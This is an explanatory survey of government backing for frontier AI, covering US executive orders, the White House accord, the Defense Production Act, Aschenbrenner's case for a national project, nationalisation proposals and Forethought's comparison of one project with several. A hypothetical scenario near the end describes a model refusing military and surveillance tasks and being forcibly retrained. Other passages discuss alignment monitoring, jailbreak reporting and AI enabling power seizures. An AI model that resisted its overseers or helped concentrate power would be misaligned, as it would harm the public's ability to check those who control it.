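# State Backing for Advanced AI: Its Effects on Safety Work, Misuse and Arms Races

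## What state backing of advanced AI means

State backing of advanced AI is any government support for developing the most capable AI systems. This support can be as limited as a research grant or as extensive as a government-run laboratory. Private companies build nearly all of these systems today, but governments already buy them, test them and help protect them from theft. Some politicians and researchers want governments to do much more.

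Supporters hope that public money and protection would give researchers the time and security to make AI safe, which competing companies may lack. The same support could give a government a tool for surveillance or war, and it could convince a rival government that it must build advanced AI as fast as possible. A programme might pay for good safety research and still start a race, so proof that backing helps safety work would not settle whether it makes the world safer.

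Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all of it. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told US agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", so in the names of US government bodies the term just means AI.

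Safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to keep AI systems under human control and prevent catastrophic accidents or harmful use. Misuse is deliberate harmful use by people, who may well work for the government or company that controls the system. An arms race is a competition in which each state speeds up development because it fears that another will get there first. By this definition, two states that spend heavily on AI for ordinary economic reasons are not yet in an arms race, though either may come to believe that the other has started one.

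### Forms of backing, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form of state backing is a grant for safety research, where the government pays and others do the work. A small recent American example is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. In it, Trump gave budget officials 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programme had money for applicants developing AI vulnerability detection, meaning tools that find weaknesses before attackers do. The order did not specify a sum.

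Testing by public institutes involves the state more closely, because officials examine a model themselves and may see it before the public does. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 for this purpose. In the United States, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, Trump used the June order to ask companies to voluntarily provide access to advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Worry about a race can limit even mild forms of backing. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had called off a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft of the order, and that he told reporters he wanted nothing to get in the way of the American lead over China.

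States can use their experience with spies and hackers to help secure advanced AI. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

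The same memorandum covers procurement, the purchase of AI for the government's own use. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), officials had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that security agencies could take on several suppliers quickly and catch up with the models that the public already uses. As a large customer, the government also gains leverage over its suppliers. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and a waiver can last no more than a year. Purchases can also bring frontier AI close to the use of force while the supplier remains wholly private. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the Secretary of War to update the rules on autonomy in weapon systems within 90 days. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department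 of War since September 2025.)

With public equity, the government becomes a part-owner. The United States took roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel under an August 2025 deal, and Trump has talked about similar stakes in AI developers. With soft nationalisation, the government gains control through contracts, rules and security designations without changing who owns the company. Some commentators saw an attempt at this in the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over limits on military use.

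A centralised project would replace several competing developers with one that a government leads or controls. In the best-known proposal, from 2024, an advisory commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. In an allied project, several friendly governments would share the lead, usually with companies as partners. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. This form would require the most commitment and coordination from governments, though each member would control less than the owner of a national project. Some programmes fit none of these forms neatly, such as the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department platform for AI-assisted science. Converge Digest noted that its founding order identified no budget.

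The risks change along this scale. A grant for safety research gives officials no model to misuse and rival states little cause for alarm, although findings that make AI easier to deploy could still speed up development. Procurement gives soldiers and intelligence officers working systems, so the danger of misuse by the state arises well before anyone discusses ownership. A centralised project would end the race among domestic companies, but it would put the most capable system under one authority. This raises the problem of power concentration, in which a few people or institutions hold much of the economic, political or military power. A foreign government could also easily see such a project as an attempt to gain a decisive lead. An allied project would spread control across several governments, but a state outside it might still see it as a hostile bloc. Someone can therefore consistently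 support the grant and oppose the project, and it is hard to assess an argument for "state backing" in general without knowing which form is proposed.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

American debates about stronger backing often focus on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and must renew periodically. Under its first title, the president can require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Another part lets the government use loans, purchases and similar support to expand production needed for defence. The act also lets the government demand information from companies about the industrial base, and gives companies some antitrust protection when they cooperate under government-approved voluntary agreements.

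President Joe Biden used the information power in October 2023 to order developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including their safety test results and the security of their weights. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for industry surveys and that Biden was using it to build a standing system of AI regulation. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the legal question open.

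The power over orders, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic early in 2026, raises a harder dispute over whether the government can demand a model without the developer's usual restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model retrained without safeguards is a new product, and that its usage policy is part of its terms of sale. The government could answer that it wants the same service as any other customer, and that a supplier cannot dictate how the armed forces use what they buy. An order to retrain a model might also be unconstitutional as compelled speech. An order that only gives the Pentagon priority for computing capacity would be much easier to defend legally.

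None of this amounts to state ownership. The act can support soft nationalisation, but a government takeover of the AI companies would need a clearer legal basis. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

### Who pays for and who directs American frontier AI

As of December 2026, private investors and customers finance frontier AI in the United States, and company executives decide what to build. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but "might" take shares in them.

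The idea of public shares has backers in the industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on top AI companies, payable in stock. The stakes under discussion in the industry are far smaller, at 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump told reporters the same week that a partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). In July OpenAI reportedly offered Washington 5 per cent, Stan writes, while Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. The administration is divided. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department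 of War, said "I hope not" when an interviewer raised the idea on 16 September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

The government now regularly invests elsewhere. It has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by researchers at the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has also reportedly considered a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, though he said on 23 November that he was concerned about legal issues, such as possible insider trading charges.

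Owning a stake in an AI company would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts a two per cent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raised the same concern about all the government's shareholdings, telling CBS News that the referee now has a personal stake in the teams. This matters for safety because a part-owner loses money when a company delays a risky release. Shares could instead help the government prevent such releases if they carried a veto, like the "golden share" that lets it block some decisions at U.S. Steel. But public discussion of AI stakes has mostly been about how to divide the profits.

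To direct AI development, the administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they do not break into other systems. Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

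Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so companies keep wide discretion over who examines them and how. But the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

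On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he works with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as members, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

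The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By the end of that period, on 12 February 2027, the group must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches. The members also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

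Michael is responsible for designing a system through which laboratories would give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and similar events. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders have already told companies they will not tolerate late notification, but that the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Democrats in Congress doubt that this is enough. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

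The reliance on prosecutors is deliberate. Trump called the Justice Department and the FBI his "guardrail" on AI in the TIME interview, as quoted in Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). The department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate civil and criminal cases that involve AI, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecutions, according to the National Law Review. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open investigations or bring charges, which may slow them down. The memorandum lists the misusers it is concerned with: foreign states and their proxies, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. It does not mention misuse by the American government.

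Task force members met representatives of the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines for some of the accord's promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. The December announcements will give outsiders their first chance to compare the companies' actions with the accord.

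### China's mix of state and private development

In China, too, private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the best-known models, but the state is more involved with them than the US government is with American developers. National and local governments invest in chipmakers and AI start-ups through public funds, including a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan set up in 2025, and some cities subsidise computing power. Public institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also train models. Since 2023, developers have had to put many public-facing generative AI services through a security assessment and register them with the authorities, who check political content as well as safety. The Chinese government combines grants, equity and much of what Americans would call soft nationalisation, but it has not publicly merged its leading developers into one centralised project.

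## The case for a government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, made the best-known argument that the United States will have to merge its leading AI developers into one project. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside a 165-page series of essays.

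*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The chapter presents its main claim as descriptive: the national security agencies will step in whether or not anyone in San Francisco likes it. But it also argues that a government project is the only sane option, and that argument could be right even if the predicted dates are wrong.

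Aschenbrenner expects a centralised project created through soft nationalisation, and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect the government to put AI researchers on the military payroll, though he does not rule it out. AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the emergency, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

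### Aschenbrenner's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
2. Private companies cannot protect it from a determined foreign state. Only the government can provide the vetting, monitoring, secure buildings and physical defence of data centres that would keep spies from copying the weights and research secrets.
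3. Private executives should not command such a weapon. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained those governments for centuries.
4. Competing companies cannot slow down at the dangerous moment. At least one of them will neglect safety to get ahead, and regulators will move too slowly to stop it.
5. A merged project could build a clear lead over authoritarian states by pooling the West's best scientists and all the chips it can find.
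6. The project could then spend part of that lead on safety, for instance by delaying a training run while researchers investigate a warning sign.

Safety is the reason for arguing that companies cannot slow down and that a country with a lead could use some of it to be more careful. The argument that a merged project could build a lead is about beating China, although Aschenbrenner also values the lead for the extra time it would give. Espionage matters for both aims. A foreign government that stole the model weights would erase the American lead, and American precautions would then matter little because the outcome would depend on the thief's precautions. The argument about who should command advanced AI is mostly about misuse, since Aschenbrenner fears that the head of an AI company could overthrow the US government.

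The strongest safety argument for a merger is that it would make slowing down easier. If five companies have similar capabilities, a pause requires all five to agree and to trust that the others are not training in secret, whereas a merged project could pause with one decision. Aschenbrenner does not claim that officials would choose well, and he says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He does say that leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best" than people recognise.

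Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage supports a merger less clearly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later text from the same camp, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories, which outsiders cannot easily check. Even if this is true, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, points out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum already directs agencies to help guard frontier models while leaving the companies separate. To argue from espionage to a merger, Aschenbrenner must also claim that the state cannot secure several developers as well as it could secure one.

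The argument about command draws much of its appeal from the comparison with nuclear weapons. A columnist also made this comparison in DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* in November 2026, asking what the Cold War would have been like if the heads of Lockheed and Boeing had controlled the bombs. Aschenbrenner adds that the laboratories' governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

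Aschenbrenner wants government to control advanced AI, but he only partly addresses the risk that the technology will remove the old checks on government. In a footnote, he observes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president. An officer can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system doing an officer's job will refuse only if someone has designed it to. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, and admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the other checks would function.

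The aims of safety and victory conflict most directly over how to use the lead, which helps safety only if someone is willing to give part of it up. Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders considering whether to delay the next training run by three months because of ambiguous alignment results. Then they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He offers no rule for this choice, and leaders who had won their funding by promising to beat China would be under great pressure to carry on. Forethought similarly argues that centralisation could make it politically harder for the United States to pause, even if it had a larger lead.

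### The commission's proposal to race

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China.

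In particular, they asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. They also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority levels for defence orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others.

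The commissioners' stated aim was to race. They did not mention safety in this recommendation or set out a plan to slow down after pulling ahead. They did not ask for a merger either, so despite the name, officials could carry out the recommendation by giving large contracts to several rival companies, which would keep competing with each other as well as with China. That would leave Aschenbrenner's main safety problem in place and give the companies more money to race with.

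The commissioners described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in advanced technology overall, with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

### Sam Altman's remark

Altman gave the idea qualified support in 2026, while defending a Pentagon contract. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War use its models on classified networks, hours after the administration said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Altman took questions about the deal on X the following night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that many of the questions touched on nationalisation. Altman answered that he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely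 on the current trajectory.

Altman did not propose a design for a government-led project, and Kahn does not report him giving the race with China as a reason. His other answers suggest he was thinking about who should have authority. He said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, and that he would also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes the core of his worldview as the belief that elected governments should outrank private companies. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about command. But Altman was trying to win over critics of a government contract at the time, and his remark does not commit OpenAI to anything.

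Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, questioned why AI companies were welcoming the state. He told CNBC that OpenAI and Anthropic had started talking about government intervention to escape legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and to secure their finances as free models cut into their business. Palantir is itself a large government contractor, and Karp favours a close partnership between the state and the software industry. Still, his suspicion raises the practical question of what the owners would get in return if the government took over these companies.

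### The case for public ownership

Some writers want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that if the two companies fail financially, the government should take them over and continue their work as a public service.

Schneier and Sanders think failure is quite possible. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform much alike, which pushes prices down, and open-source and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Neither company has collapsed, so the condition has not been met. But Schneier and Sanders argue that a company can be a poor investment and still be very useful to the public, and that the government should not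 let such a company disappear.

They would divide each company in two. The research and product side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

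The utility half of this plan has an American precedent. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that the industrialist Henry Ford bid in 1921 for government factories and the lease of a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and the federal Tennessee Valley Authority later expanded public control over the region's power. A government could similarly own data centres and power supplies while private companies kept building the models. That would broaden access to computing, but it would not by itself give officials a say over what the companies trained.

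In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a market failure. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, under which, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites AI researchers who say that their own technology could kill everyone. He writes that because the public cannot see into the laboratories, it cannot tell whether such people are building "an extinction machine" or exaggerating to attract investors.

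Many readers took the column published on 30 October as a call for a bailout. Ackerman replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He rejected the model of France's 1980s nationalisations, in which the state made huge payments to industry. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the tool to use. In an earlier piece for Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argued that only the state has power comparable to that of the AI owners, and that those owners are trying to make the state depend on them.

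Ackerman's legal route is weak because the Defense Production Act does not clearly authorise a takeover, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The plan also has a political problem. He worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security services, but the act would give its powers to the president and the defence agencies, so his plan would make AI more accountable only if the government wanted to be held accountable.

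### Why these aims call for different projects

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed stock tax on AI companies, which would also give the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. It argues that the right justifies such stakes as national security and the left as democracy, but that both would give Washington shares, vetoes and part of the profits. This is a fair description of the legal tools, but the security and democratic plans are incompatible in what they would have the government do once it had control.

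Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in secret, in a guarded building under constant surveillance, and he rejects releasing frontier models openly because China could then use them for free. Schneier and Sanders say that public models could become open and transparent, which could give China what Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret. They also regard AGI as a fanciful and antisocial goal and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, while Aschenbrenner wants as much computing power as possible to reach superintelligence by the fastest route.

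A government could not run its best model as both a military secret and an open public service, but it could combine small parts of the two plans. Aschenbrenner expects developers to keep openly releasing models a couple of years behind the frontier, and he wants private companies to sell civilian applications later.

The choice between Aschenbrenner's project and a public laboratory that releases its models depends largely on what AI will become. If AI systems remain products that many organisations can copy, Aschenbrenner's project would impose secrecy and military control for little benefit. If superintelligence arrives soon and gives its owner a decisive military advantage, the public laboratory could irreversibly give everyone dangerous capabilities at once. Ackerman does not fit easily on either side, because he shares Aschenbrenner's view of AI as a weapon but distrusts the security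 agencies that would guard it.

The same confusion has appeared in Europe. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. As Il Foglio points out, this confuses state control of AI with technological sovereignty, meaning control over the country's own data and secure, verifiable systems. Private Italian or European companies could in theory provide that sovereignty without state control.

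### Is a single project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner also argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it would be better to start early, because officials would have a couple of years to tighten security and build a working team before the most dangerous period. Forethought's researchers accept this reasoning but not the premise that a project is inevitable. They think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They respond to three arguments for inevitability.

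One economic argument is that as training runs grow more expensive, fewer organisations can afford them, until perhaps only one is left. Forethought replies that this points to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If *n* developers share the market's total revenue *R* equally and each must spend *C*, they can all cover their costs as long as *R*/*n* is at least *C*. For example, a market that brings in $250 billion can support two developers that each spend $100 billion on training. A single project might still be cheaper for society, but markets do not always produce the cheapest arrangement. Competition may also lead to more innovation, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

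The calculation assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged. In practice, rivals with similar products cut their prices, and Schneier and Sanders think this is already happening. Revenue could then fall so far that two developers could not cover their costs, even though one alone could have. The economic argument is therefore stronger than the simple version of the reply suggests, but it still gives no reason why the government should own the remaining developer.

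Another argument is that the leading developer will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. Once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly as each model helps to build a better one. The leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all its rivals. Forethought takes this danger seriously but suggests ways to prevent it. Outside overseers could watch how the leader trains and uses its models. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to systems near the frontier. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips.)

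These measures could keep one developer from ending up with all the power, but a government might not adopt them in time. The longer it waited, the more influence the leading developer would have to resist them. Selling weights would also give spies more targets, because copies would be in more places. Forethought's researchers concede that the leader would remain hugely powerful even if all the measures worked.

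The last argument, and Aschenbrenner's main one, is that national security will force the government to act. He compares AI with Covid-19. In early March 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similar shift after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. He grants that governments start slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for early American atomic research, and more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to the president and a full-scale effort to build the bomb.

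Forethought's researchers agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but point out that it can work through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Aschenbrenner himself expects something like a defence contract, so the two sides disagree over whether the companies will merge.

Aschenbrenner's predictions have not come true so far, but their dates run to 2028, so they still could. In 2026 the US government moved much closer to AI companies but left them in competition, and Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. But the journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early "dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

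The history of other technologies gives a further reason for doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry. They keep secret only the last few steps that turn ordinary inputs into a weapon. A bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival who has both still cannot build it without the blueprints. If AI is a general input like these, the armed forces could protect their own data and applications and leave model development to private companies.

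A commenter on the same post doubted that those last steps would be hard enough to copy. A few engineers at his start-up had built effective "scaffolding", the software that turns a model into a working agent, in only months. If a rival state could do the same, guarding the last steps would protect very little, and officials would have a reason to control the model itself. They could still control models at two or three companies, though each extra company would be another place to guard.

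## The case for leaving development with private companies

People who want AI development to stay with private companies give two reasons. One is that governments would build advanced AI badly and lose the lead that a national project was supposed to protect. The other is that a government might build it well and then have too much power. These concerns apply to rather different futures, since a state that cannot keep up with OpenAI is less likely to use AI to dominate everyone.

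### Competence and innovation

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government control would hinder innovation. He sees a market as a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas and find out which ones work. If the government wholly or partly owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses are acceptable. Thierer expects companies to respond by courting officials, until the industry stagnates into a "regulated monopoly".

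Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn had warned in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Jimmy Carter brought him in to deal with the board in the late 1970s. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured it so completely that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it. Thierer's recent example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

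The airline example only partly supports Thierer's argument. Passengers wanted more competition and cheaper flights, whereas some supporters of a government-led AI project want to be able to slow development, so they would count some lost innovation as a benefit. Thierer thinks the lost innovation would also end the United States' lead over other countries. The board regulated private airlines and did not own any, so Kahn's experience is also a reason to worry about any agency with the power to approve new AI models. Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative to ownership, but an agency that supervised only a handful of frontier developers could easily grow close to them.

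The economist Tyler Cowen thinks governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software and would struggle to hire top AI researchers, who can earn tens of millions of dollars. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises the column he published on this in March. Cowen grants that the Manhattan Project succeeded under central control, but observes that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role.

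The pay problem is worse for some plans than others. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service salaries, and many would probably leave. Aschenbrenner's joint venture could keep paying market rates through defence contracts. Private companies also don't deserve all the credit for progress so far. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) agrees that the public sector cannot replicate what the AI industry has built, partly because the industry gained so much from working with governments and universities.

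Someone can oppose a state-run AI developer and still support the state as a customer. Cowen wants careful military procurement, and Nighohossian, in *The government has no business in AI*, says the government should use AI tools but not develop its own, just as it should not build its own cellphone.

### What a seizure could destroy

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* explains how a government could take over such a company and still not get what it wanted. The essay is by a blogger who writes as jhallard and spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. It sets the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government will find a way to take over.

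On this account, AI laboratories differ from steel mills because nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Much of the expertise is tacit knowledge, skill and judgement that people have not written down and perhaps could not. Officials can seize chips, data and weights, but not this knowledge. The researchers who have it can move between Californian companies at will, and many are already so rich that they care more about the mission than about another million dollars. Meta used enormous pay packages to hire top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, but it had still not caught up with the leaders when jhallard was writing in 2026.

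The blogger then imagines a confrontation between the government and Anthropic:

1. The government obtains an existing model on its own terms, but within three months better models are available.
2. It demands the newest model and finds that the model refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how Anthropic trained it.
3. It forces the company to retrain the model without those refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, because staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves.
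4. Three or four crucial people resign, probably beginning with senior alignment researchers, whose work the order affected most.
5. Investors take fright, and the company can no longer easily raise the money for the computing power it has promised to buy.
6. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and the company falls behind its rivals.

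The blogger admits to inventing the details, and nearly everything in the story goes wrong. The story also concerns a company that resists, whereas Aschenbrenner predicts a more or less voluntary merger, in which researchers who believed in the emergency might work harder than before. But if jhallard is right about who would resign first, a government that coerced a company into handing over a powerful model might lose the people best able to make that model safe.

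The essay also suggests that this argument may not last, because laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers will break under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. The government could therefore wait for laboratories to automate before it acts. The argument from competence may be weakest just when AI is most powerful, and opponents of a state project will then need a reason other than the state's clumsiness.

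Cowen gives one reason for leaving development with private companies. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself". He thinks the United States might behave worse the more freely it can act, and gives the Vietnam War as an example of the harm it can do.

### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

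Forethought examines the question of power in much more detail, in what its researchers call a rough research note. They compare a single Western AGI project with several, and they expect the US government to be closely involved either way. They therefore argue for keeping several developers, which may be heavily regulated, rather than for leaving companies alone.

Merging Western AI developers into a single project should reduce racing between them, because there would be no rival Western project to beat. The reduction might be small, since teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety. Companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They will also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which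 products are safer.

A single American project could widen, narrow or barely change the US lead over China, so its effect on racing is unclear. Forethought assumes that a country with a bigger lead has less reason to race. Pooling the West's chips would speed up American development and so could make it easier to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

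Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though not about how much. The merger would remove rival developers, which have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best systems, leaving the rest of the world much weaker than the project. And it would be closer to the government, partly because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. These changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

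The government could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project from lobbying politicians and investing in the media. Forethought regards such rules as less reliable than competition, because a government can change its policy, whereas a company has to sell good products to survive.

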